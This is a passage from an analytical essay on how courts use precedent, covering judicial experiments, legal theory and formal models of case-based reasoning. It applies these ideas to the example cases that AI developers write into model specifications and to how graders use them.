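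Law professors predicted that the precedent would matter more than the defendant's character. The precedent had no detectable effect, while the rates at which judges upheld the two defendants' convictions differed by 45 percent. In their written reasons, the judges discussed the precedent and policy but never mentioned the defendant's personal characteristics. Spamann and Klöhn's American judges thus cited a precedent that seemed not to affect their decisions, the opposite of the copying without citation in China.

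Spamann and colleagues (2021), in *Judges in the Lab*, extended the experiment to 299 judges from Argentina, Brazil, China, France, Germany, India and the United States. They added a precedent that strongly favored the defendant, showed the judges a short, medium or long prison sentence as an anchor, and then asked them to set a sentence. The precedent had a barely detectable effect. Its estimated effect was smaller than those of the defendant's character and the anchor, and the researchers could rule out that it was much larger. Judges from common-law and civil-law countries did not differ systematically in the documents they read or the reasons they wrote.

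The Chinese part of this project produced a more encouraging result for precedent. Liu, Klöhn and Spamann (2019), in *Precedent and Chinese Judges*, tested 48 judges from Zhejiang province, most of them during or after classes on academic writing. The strong precedent was the tribunal's actual acquittal of this same general, with the names and the army changed, so its facts were almost identical to those of the case the judges decided.

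| Precedent | Upheld conviction of unsympathetic defendant | Upheld conviction of sympathetic defendant | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak, against the defendant | 9 of 10 | 9 of 11 | 86% |
| Weak, for the defendant | 8 of 9 | 6 of 8 | 82% |
| Strong, for the defendant | 3 of 4 | 1 of 6 | 40% |

The two weak precedents again made no difference, but the strong one cut the rate by more than half. Only 14 of the 48 judges mentioned the precedent in their reasons, and six of those refused to follow it. The strong precedent made a similar difference among the judges who didn't mention it. Judges spent an average of 2.9 minutes on the precedent and 0.8 minutes on the statute. The precedents averaged about 25,000 Chinese characters, so the judges probably relied heavily on the briefs, which discussed and linked to the key passages.

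### How far to trust the experiments

The most obvious objection to the American result is that a weak precedent should have a weak effect. A judge is reasoning properly in giving little weight to a remark that was unnecessary to the earlier decision. The multi-country study partly addresses this objection by including a strong precedent, but its main estimate combines strong and weak precedents.

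Both the positive and the negative results come from small samples. The study of 32 judges could have detected only a large effect, and in the Chinese study only ten judges saw the strong precedent. Liu and colleagues reply that their statistical tests already allow for small samples, and that a shift of about 45 percentage points is plausible because they had expected one closer to 100. That is fair, but the result is fragile. If one more of the ten judges had upheld the conviction, the difference from the group with the unfavorable precedent would have missed the usual 5 percent threshold for statistical significance. The difference from both weak groups combined would still have met it.

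The setting was also artificial, because the judges worked alone on foreign law, with no colleagues to persuade and no risk of reversal. They played members of the appeals chamber that had issued the precedent, not of a lower court. Guiding cases come from a higher court and a developer's examples come from the grader's employer, so I wouldn't assume that judges or graders treat them as lightly as the judges in these experiments treated a ruling from their own chamber.

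In *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought*, Klerman and Spamann (2024) gave 61 US federal judges 50 minutes to decide a car accident case, having published their analysis plan in advance. They varied the state where the court sat, the state where the accident happened and which side deserved sympathy, to test whether the applicable law mattered and whether a precise rule constrained judges more than a broad standard. They found at best weak evidence of either. They also found no evidence that sympathy mattered, in contrast to the large effect reported in 2016. The experiment didn't vary a precedent, but because the case was more familiar to American judges, it is harder to attribute the earlier results entirely to unfamiliar international law.

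Experiments could be bigger if they used people who are easier to recruit than judges, but those people may not behave like judges. *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision Making* (2024) compared 31 federal judges with 91 students from elite American law schools on the same detailed case. The students' decisions followed the law and not sympathy, while the judges' followed sympathy and not the law. In *Experimental Investigations of Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), Holste and Spamann therefore argue that we can learn much about courts only from fairly realistic experiments with real judges.

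A simpler experiment in China suggests the opposite about both precedent and students. Chen and Li, in *The Foundations of Judicial Diffusion in China*, gave judges a three-sentence description of a criminal case and told some of them how another court at the same level had ruled. This changed how judges interpreted a vague provision on leniency but did not shorten the sentences they recommended. Law students responded to the earlier ruling much as judges did. The other court's ruling must have stood out far more beside three sentences than it would beside a full case file, so I take this as evidence of what a precedent can do when a judge has little other information.

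The mismatch between students and judges suggests that pilot tests could mislead a developer, because staff who try out an exemplar for an afternoon may follow it more faithfully than graders who handle similar conversations all day.

### Agreement between judges

A precedent can change decisions without making them more consistent. In the Chinese experiment, two randomly chosen judges would have agreed 74 percent of the time in the group with the weak, unfavorable precedent, but only 47 percent of the time in the group with the strong one, because some judges followed it and others didn't. The split in that group also partly reflected how sympathetic the defendant was, which should have been irrelevant. Five of the six judges with the sympathetic defendant reversed the conviction, but only one of the four with the unsympathetic defendant did. These samples are tiny, but they show why an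 average shift toward the approved answer is a poor measure of consistency.

Researchers cannot measure this kind of agreement directly from court records, because two courts almost never decide the same dispute independently. They could compare how much awards varied in cases like No. 24 before and after its publication, but they would have to allow for changes in the law, the mix of disputes and which judgments courts put online. Counting citations or copied passages avoids these problems but does not measure agreement.

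A developer can test the effect of an exemplar more easily, because it can give the same conversation to many graders. It could show the exemplar to a randomly chosen half of them, then compare the two halves' verdicts and how often graders within each half agree. Each conversation should come in two versions that differ in something irrelevant, such as whether the user is polite. The developer should also write down the right answer beforehand, since an exemplar with a misleading headnote could make everyone agree on the wrong one.

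### Getting an exemplar used

Publishing a case where people already look can make judges use it more. *Trial by Internet* (Thompson, Flanagan and colleagues, 2022) describes a randomized field experiment in which law students wrote Wikipedia articles about decided cases. The articles led judges to cite those cases more often and influenced the wording of their opinions. Thompson and colleagues worry about this because anyone can edit Wikipedia and it has no legal authority. This is the most realistic of the experiments, because the judges were doing real work and didn't have to imagine themselves on a foreign tribunal. But it measured citations and wording, so it doesn't show whether the articles changed who won.

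China's guiding cases have official authority and are included in every search, yet courts did not respond to most citations of them. A developer that only adds exemplars to a spec should expect busy graders to ignore many of them too. It would probably do better to show a grader the relevant exemplar alongside the conversation and ask whether it applies before accepting a score. This would also make it harder for graders to ignore an exemplar without saying so.

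The maintainers would still need to look for cases where graders overlooked an exemplar or applied it without citing it. They could sample conversations to which the exemplar should have applied, much as the 397 decisions on pre-existing conditions provided a baseline for No. 24, and check the graders' explanations for the exemplar's reasoning as well as its number. Otherwise they might withdraw an exemplar for lack of use when graders have learned it well enough to stop citing it.

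## Legal theory on guidance by cases, and proposals for case law for AI

A grader who wants to follow an exemplar still has to decide what following it involves. H.L.A. Hart gave the example of a father who takes off his hat in church and expects his son to learn by watching. The boy can't tell from the act alone whether he should also use his left hand or put the hat under the seat. Hart and two later legal theorists, Cass Sunstein and Ronald Dworkin, disagree about how a case guides later ones, and the proposals for an AI case law build on their answers.

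### Hart, Sunstein and Dworkin

For Hart, law consists mainly of general rules. In one of his examples, a boy is told to follow his father's behaviour in church, and he needs a rule to tell him which parts of that behaviour count. The words in a rule have a clear core and an uncertain edge. A ban on vehicles in a park plainly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers roller skates. At the edge, a judge has to make what Hart called "a fresh choice between open alternatives", guided by social aims. Each decision then settles a little more of the rule's meaning.

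In Sunstein's view, lawyers compare a new dispute with earlier ones and look for a narrow principle that explains the earlier results, without asking what justice requires in general. They can often agree on a result for different reasons, which Sunstein calls an incompletely theorized agreement. Dorf on Law's *Dworkin, Determinacy and the War on Terror* (2013) gives an example in which people agree that Sheila is the best person for a job without agreeing on what makes an ideal candidate. Sunstein values such agreements because they allow people with different moral views to live under the same decisions.

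Dworkin thought a case could guide later ones only through the principles that justify it. He compared a judge to someone writing the next chapter of a chain novel. As Legal Planet's *Dworkin Does Dallas* (2013) explains, a writer who inherits a romance can't suddenly turn it into science fiction. A judge's decision must first fit the earlier cases reasonably well. If several readings fit, the judge chooses the one that shows the law in its best moral light.

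Dworkin's idea of fit requires more than consistency with past decisions. In one example, a woman suffered shock when she saw her injured family in hospital, some two hours after a road accident. English courts had previously compensated people who suffered shock at the scene. A rule that covers shock at the scene but not later would explain those awards, but Dworkin's ideal judge rejects it because it draws a line without stating any principle of justice. Caputo contrasts this with how a model fits its training data, learning whatever patterns are there, including bad ones.

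### One request under three theories

Kolt and colleagues describe an AI system instructed to use public information to identify the people behind anonymous social media accounts. The developer's standing instructions, known as the system prompt, include "respect privacy". Suppose the user owns a café and wants to identify someone who keeps claiming, from an anonymous account, that the café gave people food poisoning. Suppose the spec also has two exemplars on privacy. In one, the approved response is to help a tenant look up a landlord's company in a public register, and in the other it is to refuse to work out a stranger's home address from holiday photos.

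A grader who follows Hart would say that "respect privacy" clearly covers the home address, clearly doesn't cover the register, and may or may not cover the café request. Somebody has to decide the café request with the developer's aims in mind and record the choice as a new decision. Writing that the existing exemplars had already settled it would be misleading.

Sunstein's method in *Analogical Reasoning* (2021) starts by comparing an earlier case, with features *x*, *y* and *z*, to a new one with *x*, *y* and *q*. If a principle that depends only on *x* and *y* explains the earlier result, it also covers the new case. Here *x* is a private person and *y* is a trail of scattered public posts. The photos in the earlier case could reveal an address (*z*), and the account in the new case could reveal a name (*q*). A narrow principle against piecing together such posts to expose a private person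 would cover both. A privacy campaigner, a free-speech lawyer who worries about silencing critics, and a company lawyer who worries about lawsuits could all support a refusal without having to persuade one another.

A follower of Dworkin would ask which principle best justifies the two exemplars together. One candidate is that people should control what strangers can learn about them, and another is that a model should not expose people to retaliation. A rule against combining more than two public sources might also match both exemplars, but a Dworkinian would reject it because it has no moral point. Both of the other principles support refusing the café owner.

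The theories give different advice if the posts suggest that a rival café is running the account and inventing the poisonings. The request now also resembles the landlord exemplar, because a business is hiding behind another name. The lawyers and the campaigner may no longer agree. Sunstein's method would favor a narrow decision about this one account, if they can reach one. Dworkin's would require the grader to choose between the two principles, and the one about retaliation might well allow the model to help. Hart's follower would again say that the rule does not settle the case and pass the choice to whoever has authority to make it.

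Kolt and colleagues recommend that a system consult similar precedents and consider the purpose of its system prompt. They deliberately don't choose between the legal theories. Their advice works for the original request, but in the rival café case, the nearest precedent and the purpose of the rule may lead to different answers. A spec that recommends both methods should state which one prevails, or at least who decides.

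The theories also affect what an exemplar should record. If its approvers agreed only on the answer, a headnote stating a broad principle would misrepresent their agreement. They could instead put the narrow rule they all accept in the headnote and list their separate reasons below, like the reporters' notes in a restatement. Those reasons would help a later grader see that the agreement on anonymous critics might not extend to rival businesses.

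### What makes two cases alike

Sunstein concedes a serious problem with reasoning from cases. Any two cases have infinitely many similarities and differences, so a lawyer needs criteria for which similarities matter, and the cases cannot supply them. Larry Alexander goes further in *Bad Beginnings* and calls analogical reasoning in law "a fantasy". He complains that, in Sunstein's account, people somehow just grasp that a green Honda is like the blue Ford that legislators had in mind when they banned cars from the park. If a principle explains the likeness, the lawyer is reasoning from that principle rather than by analogy.

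Distinguishing cases requires reasons too. *Exemplary Reasoning* (Brewer, 1996) discusses *Mills v. Wyman*, in which a father promised to repay a stranger who had cared for his sick adult son. Courts had enforced some promises that rested on a moral duty, such as a promise to pay a debt that was too old to sue on. The court refused to enforce the father's promise because the people who made those earlier promises had once received something in exchange, and he had not. His case differed from the earlier ones in countless other ways, and only a view about why courts enforce promises could show that this difference mattered.

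Sunstein replies that broad principles can be worse. Someone committed to a broad principle can nearly always find a precedent that seems to support it. In *Buck v. Bell* (1927), the US Supreme Court upheld a law that let the state sterilize people against their will. Justice Holmes drew an analogy to compulsory vaccination, but Sunstein argues that Holmes was really reasoning from a very general idea of public welfare and never tested it against narrower principles that also explained the earlier cases.

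Graders need principles to judge which cases are similar to an exemplar, and they need exemplars because principles alone are too easy to stretch. Sunstein later accepted that analogy needs some theory, and Caputo concludes that rules and cases have to support each other.

Sunstein (2001), in *Of Artificial Intelligence and Legal Reasoning*, argued that computers of the time could not reason by analogy because they could not identify the principle that links or separates two cases. A current language model can suggest several such principles in seconds. It is harder to choose one that the developer would accept after seeing its results in other cases.

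### Building a repository of cases

Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Case Repositories*, tried to make the relevant similarities explicit. They started with 33 legal questions that people might ask an AI system, many from the Reddit forum r/legaladvice. In one, the owner of a mobile game company asks what its legal strategy should be. The company has millions of American users, sells user data and runs ads.

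They then held six online workshops with 20 legal experts, mostly practising lawyers. The experts considered five kinds of response:

- a warning that the question may violate the content policy
- a refusal that recommends a professional
- general advice
- a specific answer with facts
- a follow-up question

They said which kinds of response were appropriate and which facts affected their view. For the game company, these facts included where it operates, whether children play, what kind of data it collects, what its terms of service say and whether its advertisers collect data too. Their answers give a repository more useful detail than a simple choice between answering and refusing would.

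Next, GPT-4 wrote new versions of each question by varying one of these facts. When it varied the advertisers' role, they collected no data in one version, collected data but kept it to themselves in another, and shared it with the game company in a third. Members of the public would then rate the five responses to each version for appropriateness and harm, and edit versions that made no sense. Feng and colleagues were still looking for a way to tell when they had enough ratings.

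The new versions change more than the relevant sentence. In the original, the owner asks about legal strategy in general, while in all three new versions the owner asks specifically about privacy, advertising rules and user consent. If raters prefer a specific answer to a new version, the narrower question could be the reason. A developer using this method should have someone compare each new version with the original line by line, or have a program replace only the relevant sentence.

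Caputo, who later began working with this team, objects instead that the experts decide in advance which facts matter, so the repository may leave out facts that matter to everyone else. Caputo would let a language model vary the cases freely and see which differences change people's answers. This would be more open, but it runs into Sunstein's problem of infinite similarity, because a model could generate thousands of cases that differ only in the game's color scheme. It seems better to keep the experts' list and let the public add to it.

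### Rules and cases together

Caputo's main proposal combines a repository with the written principles of Constitutional AI. Caputo compares Constitutional AI to Dworkin's theory because both use general principles to choose among possible answers. In one experiment, Anthropic researchers gave a model little more than the instruction to do what is good for humanity. The model detected harm better than one trained on human ratings, but the researchers warned that it had to supply its own meaning for "good". More specific principles gave them finer control.

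Under Caputo's plan, members of the public would choose principles and then decide sample cases that a language model had written to test those principles. If a case involved both fairness and free expression, the system would show it to people who had chosen either one. When people with different principles chose the same answer, that answer would become a fixed point for training. Sunstein calls this kind of agreement "incompletely theorized." A few higher-order principles would settle conflicts and protect minorities. Caputo thinks developers could build this fairly easily but would need experiments to find out whether it improves a model's behavior.

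One drawback is that people with different principles agree most readily on easy cases. They would probably disagree about the rival café, where an exemplar is needed more than for the café owner's original request. A developer should therefore keep the cases people disagree on, because they show where somebody has to make a decision and explain it.

### A court for AI

Caputo's plan leaves open who would have authority over the cases. In *Public Constitutional AI*, Abiri (2024) proposes an AI court for a country in which the public has helped write a constitution for AI. Anyone who believed that an AI system had violated this constitution could sue. The court would apply the constitution and its own precedents, publish its ruling and add the case to a public repository. Developers of the most capable models would have to train new ones on the constitution and the latest rulings. A country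 could encourage this by limiting the liability of developers who complied.

In Abiri's example, a lending system turns down qualified applicants from some minority neighborhoods more often than white applicants with similar finances. The exemplar for this case would be unusual because the court's record would have to include the comparison between groups. Nobody can see a difference in refusal rates from one loan application. The same is true of a chatbot that gives slightly worse advice to some users than to others.

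Abiri calls the proposal a thought experiment and admits that courts would struggle to review the decisions of opaque models and that constant retraining is impractical. The rulings would therefore mostly affect future models. Feng and colleagues designed their repository so that developers can use it without training a model on it, which would avoid part of the delay. If a model looked up the court's cases as it answered, a ruling could take effect as soon as the court published it, though the model might still fail to apply it.

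### Objections to the comparison with courts

Judges normally cite the precedents they rely on and have to explain why they depart from others. A model trained on thousands of examples does neither unless someone asks, because each example shifts its weights only slightly and its answers don't show which examples affected them.

Judges resemble models in this respect more than their written opinions suggest. Chinese judges copied guiding cases without naming them, and the American judges in Spamann and Klöhn's experiment discussed a precedent that seemed to have no effect on their decisions. Schauer and Spellman (2017) argue in *Analogy, Expertise, and Experience* that legal analogy begins with a perception of similarity that depends on training and experience. Fine-tuning may give models a comparable sense of similarity.

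A written opinion is useful even if it leaves out how the judge arrived at the result, because the losing side can attack its reasons and a later court can test them on new facts. Abiri would gain some of this benefit by having models cite the precedents they relied on, so that people could argue that a precedent was wrong or didn't apply. Kolt and colleagues warn that a model's written reasoning often doesn't give the real reasons for its output. Developers should therefore check whether a model actually relied on the precedents it cites. If a cited precedent is in the prompt, they can remove it or reverse its outcome and see whether the answer changes.

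The lack of an appeal court is harder to answer. A litigant who wins an appeal gets a different result, but a user who receives a bad refusal usually gets nothing, even if the developer later fixes the model. Caputo points out that Congress can overturn a court's reading of a statute by passing a new law, and a developer can correct a model's reading of a clause in much the same way. Such a correction helps only future users. A developer can make it quickly for everyone at once, but a mistaken correction would spread just as fast.

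A developer also writes the rules, approves the exemplars and judges the results. American regulatory agencies often make rules and decide cases under them too, but people can usually challenge their decisions in court. The lack of outside review is therefore a more serious problem for AI than the combination of roles. Public consultation only partly makes up for it. Anthropic once gathered principles from about 1,000 people and turned them into a 75-principle constitution, which overlapped with its own by about half. Two groups of participants disagreed sharply on some points, and the constitution followed the larger group. An outside panel with the power to reopen individual exemplars would give the smaller group a way to object.

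Review by many people also matters for the quality of the cases. In *A Defense of Analogical Reasoning in Law*, Sherwin (1999) defends analogical reasoning partly because it gives judges a wealth of data and draws on the work of many judges over time. A small team that writes a few hundred exemplars in a month gets neither advantage, even if it carefully copies the format of case law.

Most exemplars are also invented, while court cases come from real disputes in which each side has a reason to find weaknesses in the other's argument. Kolt and colleagues count this among the law's main strengths. Invented cases are easier to vary, and Feng and colleagues did start from questions that real people had asked. But somebody who asks for advice online presents only one side. The players whose data the game company sells never appear, and the raters' questions about harm cover only the raters and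 others who ask the same thing. The café request also leaves out the person with the most to lose, who is the one behind the account. A developer could assign someone to argue for the absent person before it approves an exemplar, and add a rating for harm to people outside the conversation.

Specification writers could also borrow cases that people have already litigated. Boeglin (2026), in *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law*, argues that existing law can guide AI. In one example, a user asks an assistant to book the best hotel in Speedway, Indiana, on the weekend of a famous car race. A room there costs $1,000, and an equally good hotel in nearby Indianapolis is much cheaper. Courts have long decided cases about employees and other agents who had to interpret vague instructions, and those decisions could serve as examples for the assistant. Boeglin acknowledges the likely objection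 that the law is incomplete and was made for humans. There may be little case law, for example, on how to answer a question about shoplifting.

Finally, case law can entrench early mistakes. The Supreme Court has never expressly overruled *Buck v. Bell*. Decisions that seem permanent can also be overruled. Sunstein once used *Roe v. Wade* as an example of a fixed point that legal theories had to accommodate, but the Court overruled it in 2022. A repository could entrench mistakes faster than a court does, because a language model can turn one badly judged question into dozens of variations before anyone notices. If maintainers then test new exemplars only for consistency with the old ones, a correct exemplar that conflicts with them will appear to be wrong.

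In Dworkin's theory, a judge can treat a few precedents as errors if the rest support a better principle. Giving every grader that power would be risky, since each could discard any exemplar they found inconvenient, but the maintainers need it. Maintainers could regularly give old requests to people who have never seen the approved answers, and reconsider any exemplar whose answer those people would not choose.

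## Formal models of consistency among precedents

Researchers in AI and law have developed definitions that let a computer check whether two precedents conflict. They describe each case by its factors, the facts that count for or against an outcome. A developer could describe the examples in a model specification the same way.

Suppose a spec has two exemplars about users who ask for a profile of a named person. Two factors favor answering and two favor refusing:

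- p1: the person is a public figure
- p2: the facts come from published sources
- d1: the profile would include the person's home address
- d2: the conversation shows signs of harassment

Case 1 has p1, p2 and d1, and the approved response is to write the profile. Case 2 has p1, d1 and d2, and the approved response is to refuse.

A full description of a case is written (X, R, s), where X is the set of factors present, R is the reason for the decision, and s is the winning side. The reason is a set of factors favoring the winning side that the decision-maker considered strong enough to outweigh all the opposing factors present. Someone has to write R down, much as an editor writes the main points of a guiding case. Suppose the editor of Case 1 recorded p1 as the reason, meaning that the model may write the profile because the person is a public figure.

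### The result model

The philosopher John Horty proposed two models of how past cases constrain new ones. The result model looks only at factors and outcomes. If a precedent came out for one side, a new case that is at least as strong for that side must come out the same way. Write Xs for the factors in X that favor the winner and Xo for those that favor the other side. A precedent with factors X then forces a new case with factors Y to come out for s if

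Xs ⊆ Ys and Yo ⊆ Xo

where A ⊆ B means that B contains everything in A. In other words, the new case has every factor that favored the winner and no opposing factor that the precedent lacked. As van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues (2024), in *A Fortiori Case-Based Reasoning*, explain, the same test works for quantities. If a court has classed a 30-year-old with five earlier offences as likely to reoffend, it must class a 24-year-old with ten the same way, assuming that risk falls with age and rises with the number of offences.

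Case 1 forces the model to answer a similar request that leaves out the home address. Case 2 forces it to refuse a user who shows signs of harassment and wants a private person's address. The two outcomes are consistent because neither case forces the opposite outcome in the other: Case 2 lacks the published sources, and Case 1 lacks the harassment. Four factors can combine in 16 ways, and these two cases settle only four of those combinations.

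### The reason model

Horty's reason model gets more out of each case by using the recorded reason. A decision implies that its reason outranks any combination of the opposing factors present:

R > V for every V ⊆ Xo

Any larger set of factors that includes R and favors the same side outranks them too. Case 1, with p1 as its reason, implies that p1 outranks d1. In *Constraint and Freedom in the Common Law*, Horty argues that courts are best thought of as building a shared ranking of reasons piece by piece, with each court responding to the facts of one dispute.

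Two cases with opposite outcomes conflict if each one ranks its own reason above the other's. This happens when both reasons were present in both cases:

R1 ⊆ X2 and R2 ⊆ X1

The reason for Case 1, p1, is also present in Case 2, so the first half of the test is satisfied. The second half depends on what the editor of Case 2 wrote.

| Reason recorded for Case 2 | Implied ranking | Conflict with Case 1? |
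|---|---|---|
| d1 | The home address outranks public status | Yes, because Case 1 ranks them the other way |
| d2 | Harassment outranks public status | No, because Case 1 has no signs of harassment |
| d1 and d2 together | The two combined outrank public status | No, for the same reason |

The requests and the approved responses are the same in all three rows. A consistency check that compares only outcomes would therefore show no difference between the rows. A developer that stores examples only as pairs of requests and responses could not run the fuller check.

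The two harmless annotations still lead to different decisions later. Suppose a user who shows signs of harassment asks for a profile of a public figure without the address, and without relying on published sources. The model must refuse if the recorded reason is d2, but it may answer if the reason is d1 and d2 together, because nobody has decided whether harassment is enough by itself. The two exemplars settle eight of the 16 combinations with d2 as the reason, and six with the joint reason. The shorter reason seems better, since a developer probably wouldn't want the refusal to depend on whether the user also asked for an address.

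A short reason can also do harm. Because the editor of Case 1 recorded only p1, the model must include the home address of any public figure when there is no sign of harassment, even if the facts don't come from published sources. The editor probably didn't intend that. Recording p1 and p2 together would leave requests without published sources undecided. It would also remove the conflict with Case 2, because Case 2 lacks p2, whatever reason its editor had recorded.

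*Modelling and Explaining Legal Case-based Reasoners through Classifiers* (2022) treats the result model as a special kind of reason model, in which the reason always includes every factor that favored the winner. So if two exemplars conflict even under the result model, no choice of reasons can reconcile them, and the maintainers have to change an answer or identify a factor they overlooked. If they conflict only under the reason model, at least one of the recorded reasons is too broad, and an editor may be able to narrow it without changing either answer.

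Courts make repairs of this kind too. Mullins (2026), in *Distinguishing and Reinterpreting in the Reason Model of Precedent*, examines courts that escape a binding precedent by reinterpreting it so that it depends on facts the earlier court did not mention in its reasons. Adding p2 to the reason for Case 1 would be an example. The original editor may well have meant to include p2, but if every grader could add facts to a recorded reason, the reason would constrain nobody. It would be safer if only the maintainers could change a reason, and if they published each change as a new version and reran the conflict check.

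### Deciding when the exemplars already conflict

The result model can require opposite outcomes in the same case if the set of precedents already contains a conflict. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) gives a small example. One court decided for the plaintiff, and another then decided for the defendant in a case that was stronger for the plaintiff. A third case must be decided for the plaintiff because of the first and for the defendant because of the second.

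The original reason model also fails when the existing precedents are inconsistent. It permits a decision only if the whole set is consistent afterwards, so in that case it permits none. Canavotto (2022), in *Precedential Constraint Derived from Inconsistent Case Bases*, develops a remedy that Horty had suggested. A new decision may leave old conflicts in place but must not add a new one. A conflict is a pair of reasons that each outrank the other.

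Suppose the reason for Case 2 is d1, so that p1 and d1 each outrank the other. A new request has all four factors. The model cannot consistently refuse solely because of the home address, since that would rank d1 above p1 and p2 combined, which contradicts Case 1 and goes further than Case 2. It can refuse because of the harassment, with or without the address as a further reason, since no exemplar ranks harassment below another factor. It also cannot answer solely because of public status, which Case 2 ranks below the address. It can answer because the facts come from published sources, with or without public status as a further reason, since Case 2 did not involve published sources. The grader can therefore reach either result, but not solely for the reason recorded in Case 1 or Case 2.

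To apply this rule, a maintainer looks for two kinds of earlier case. A defeater is a case that conflicts with the proposed decision. A supporter is a case decided the same way as the proposed decision, for a reason that the proposed decision's reason includes, despite all the opposing factors now present. The rule forbids a decision only if it has at least one defeater and no supporter. Canavotto proves that some decision is always permitted and that a court never has to decide for both sides.

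Conflicting precedents can even require a particular result. In an example from Canavotto, three people who have moved abroad ask to change the country where they pay income tax. Mr. A has a permanent job in the new country but loses because he has spent only a month there. Mrs. B has spent the same time there and has a permanent job and a local bank account. She wins because of the job. The decisions conflict because the short stay outweighed the job in Mr. A's case but not in Mrs. B's. Mr. C also has a permanent job and a month's stay, but he still owns a house in his home country. He must lose because the case against him is stronger than the one against Mr. A. Mrs. B's win doesn't help him, since she had no house in her home country.

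If both sides have defeaters and supporters, Canavotto suggests preferring a decision with fewer defeaters and at least as many supporters. That could work badly for exemplars, because a team can write 20 variations of one request in an afternoon and outnumber the exemplars from everyone else. Maintainers who count supporters should count each family of variations once.

### Priority by rank and date

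Courts usually settle such conflicts by asking which court ranks higher or which decision came later. *When Precedents Clash* (2024) builds both considerations into a formal model. It also covers decisions made *per incuriam* (through lack of care), in which a court overlooked a precedent from a higher court. In some earlier models, a set of precedents that contained such a decision could not determine the outcome of any new case. The 2024 model discards the careless decision, but it still does not allow a lower court to ignore a higher court's decision for being careless.

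A rule that the newest exemplar prevails is easy to apply, but it can turn an oversight into a change of policy. Suppose a new editor who has never seen Case 1 adds Case 2 with d1 as its reason. Under the newest-first rule, home addresses now outrank public status, although nobody chose to overturn the earlier ranking. If a senior body had approved Case 1, a *per incuriam* rule would discard Case 2 instead. The maintainers can tell an oversight from a deliberate change only if each exemplar lists the earlier ones that its editor considered. If the exemplars have equal rank and both editors were careful, a group still has to choose between them, as Taiwan's Grand Chambers do.

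Rank can also affect how freely a decision-maker may distinguish precedents. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* describes a strict model in which a precedent binds whenever its reason applies to the new case, even if the cases differ in other ways. A developer could hold graders to this model and let only maintainers distinguish precedents, but the reasons would then have to be much longer, with their exceptions written in. Otherwise, Case 1 would require a profile for every request about a public figure, including the one in Case 2.

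### Landmark cases

Many cases in a large set add no constraint, because others already force the same outcome. Van Woerkom and colleagues call a case a landmark if the rest of the set does not force its outcome. They prove that, under the result model, the landmarks alone force every outcome that the whole set forces.

In some datasets, very few cases are landmarks. One dataset contains all 1,024 combinations of ten yes-or-no facts in a simplified version of Dutch tort law, and only 18 of them are landmarks. Another describes 8,124 mushrooms and has 23 landmarks. A maintainer with a set like these could check by hand the few dozen exemplars that create all the constraint.

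However, a single landmark with an unusual outcome can make many other cases inconsistent. Van Woerkom and colleagues tested the model on records of 5,873 people arrested in the United States, where the outcome was whether they committed another offence within two years. The set had 88 landmarks, and only 8.1 percent of its cases were consistent with the others. One landmark was the case of a 23-year-old man with 11 earlier offences who did not reoffend. Under the result model, almost anyone older with fewer offences should not reoffend either, so his case alone forced the outcomes of about 4,000 others. The case of a 49-year-old woman with no earlier offences who did reoffend forced the opposite outcome in nearly 5,000 cases.

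The poor result is unsurprising, because people who reoffend are not following a precedent. When the researchers reduced the data to age and number of offences and replaced the real outcomes with a simple rule's predictions, the set became fully consistent and had six landmarks. Human graders are probably between these two cases in consistency, since they try to treat like requests alike but make mistakes. If an exemplar forces the answers to an unusually large number of other exemplars and contradicts many of them, a second person should check it before anyone rewrites them.

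### What happens as the set grows

Each new exemplar can reduce the freedom that earlier ones left. Suppose the recorded reasons are p1 for Case 1 and d2 for Case 2, which together settle eight of the 16 combinations. The developer then adds a third exemplar, in which the facts about a private person come from published sources but the model refuses because the profile would include a home address. That settles three more combinations and leaves five open. In the result model, adding cases never reopens a question that earlier ones settled. Van Woerkom and colleagues note that this does not hold in a newer version that allows reasoning in several steps.

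The number of possible conflicts grows faster than the number of cases. A set of *n* cases has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so 100 exemplars have 4,950 pairs and 1,000 have 499,500. The 5,332 cases in China's national case database have about 14.2 million pairs, which would take one person 27 years to check at one minute per pair without a break.

A computer has far less to do. Only cases with opposite outcomes can conflict, so if *p* cases went one way and *q* the other, it has to check *p* × *q* pairs. For the Chinese database, that would be at most about 7.1 million pairs if every case had one of two outcomes. Canavotto shows that checking one new decision takes at most *p* + 2*q* comparisons, where *p* is the number of earlier cases that went the other way and *q* the number that went the same way. With an even split, that is about 8,000 comparisons. Most of the work is recording the factors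 and reasons, which somebody has to do once for every case.

Dividing the cases by issue helps even more. If every issue in China's database had two cases, the usual limit, only 2,666 pairs would concern the same issue, and people could review those themselves. Reviewers comparing only those pairs would miss conflicts between exemplars filed under different issues, such as one on privacy and one on biographical writing that both apply to the same profile.

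### Deleting cases without losing coverage

A developer may want to shrink its exemplar set, because a prompt has limited room and every exemplar needs upkeep. Builders of older AI systems faced a similar choice in case-based reasoning, where a program solves a new problem by finding a similar one in its memory and adapting the solution. Searching the memory takes longer as it fills up, but without the right case the program may be unable to solve a problem at all.

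Smyth and Keane (1995), in *Remembering To Forget*, proposed choosing which cases to delete based on what the remaining ones could still solve. A case's coverage is the set of problems it can solve. A case is pivotal if no other case can solve its problem, and auxiliary if another case covers everything it covers and more. Cases with the same coverage form a support group, of which only one needs to be kept. A spanning case links areas that other cases already cover, so it becomes necessary only if some of those cases are deleted.

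Suppose a developer has five exemplars about theft. The developer shows a model only one of them and tests which of the requests in all five the model answers correctly.

| Exemplar | Requests answered correctly | Category |
|---|---|---|
| A: a shopkeeper asks about shoplifting | A, B | Pivotal |
| B: a bookseller asks about stolen books | B | Auxiliary |
| C: a station manager asks about pickpockets | C, D | Support |
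| D: a museum guard asks about small thefts | C, D | Support |
| E: a user plans to visit a rival's shop | E | Pivotal |

The developer can delete B first, because A covers it, and then either C or D. If it deletes D, C becomes pivotal, because nothing else covers those two requests. The developer should stop there, since deleting any of the remaining three would leave at least one request uncovered.

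Smyth and Keane tried this on a program that estimated the value of houses. Its 50 cases consisted of 20 pivotal ones, five auxiliary ones and 25 in seven support groups. The smallest set with full coverage therefore had 27 cases, the 20 pivotal ones and one from each group. They then gave the program 160 problems and let it store new solutions, keeping at most 75 cases at a time. When it deleted cases by their method, it could still solve every problem at the end. With random deletion, its ability fell to 86 percent of the original level. It fell furthest, to 80 percent, with a common alternative, deleting the cases that saved the least time.

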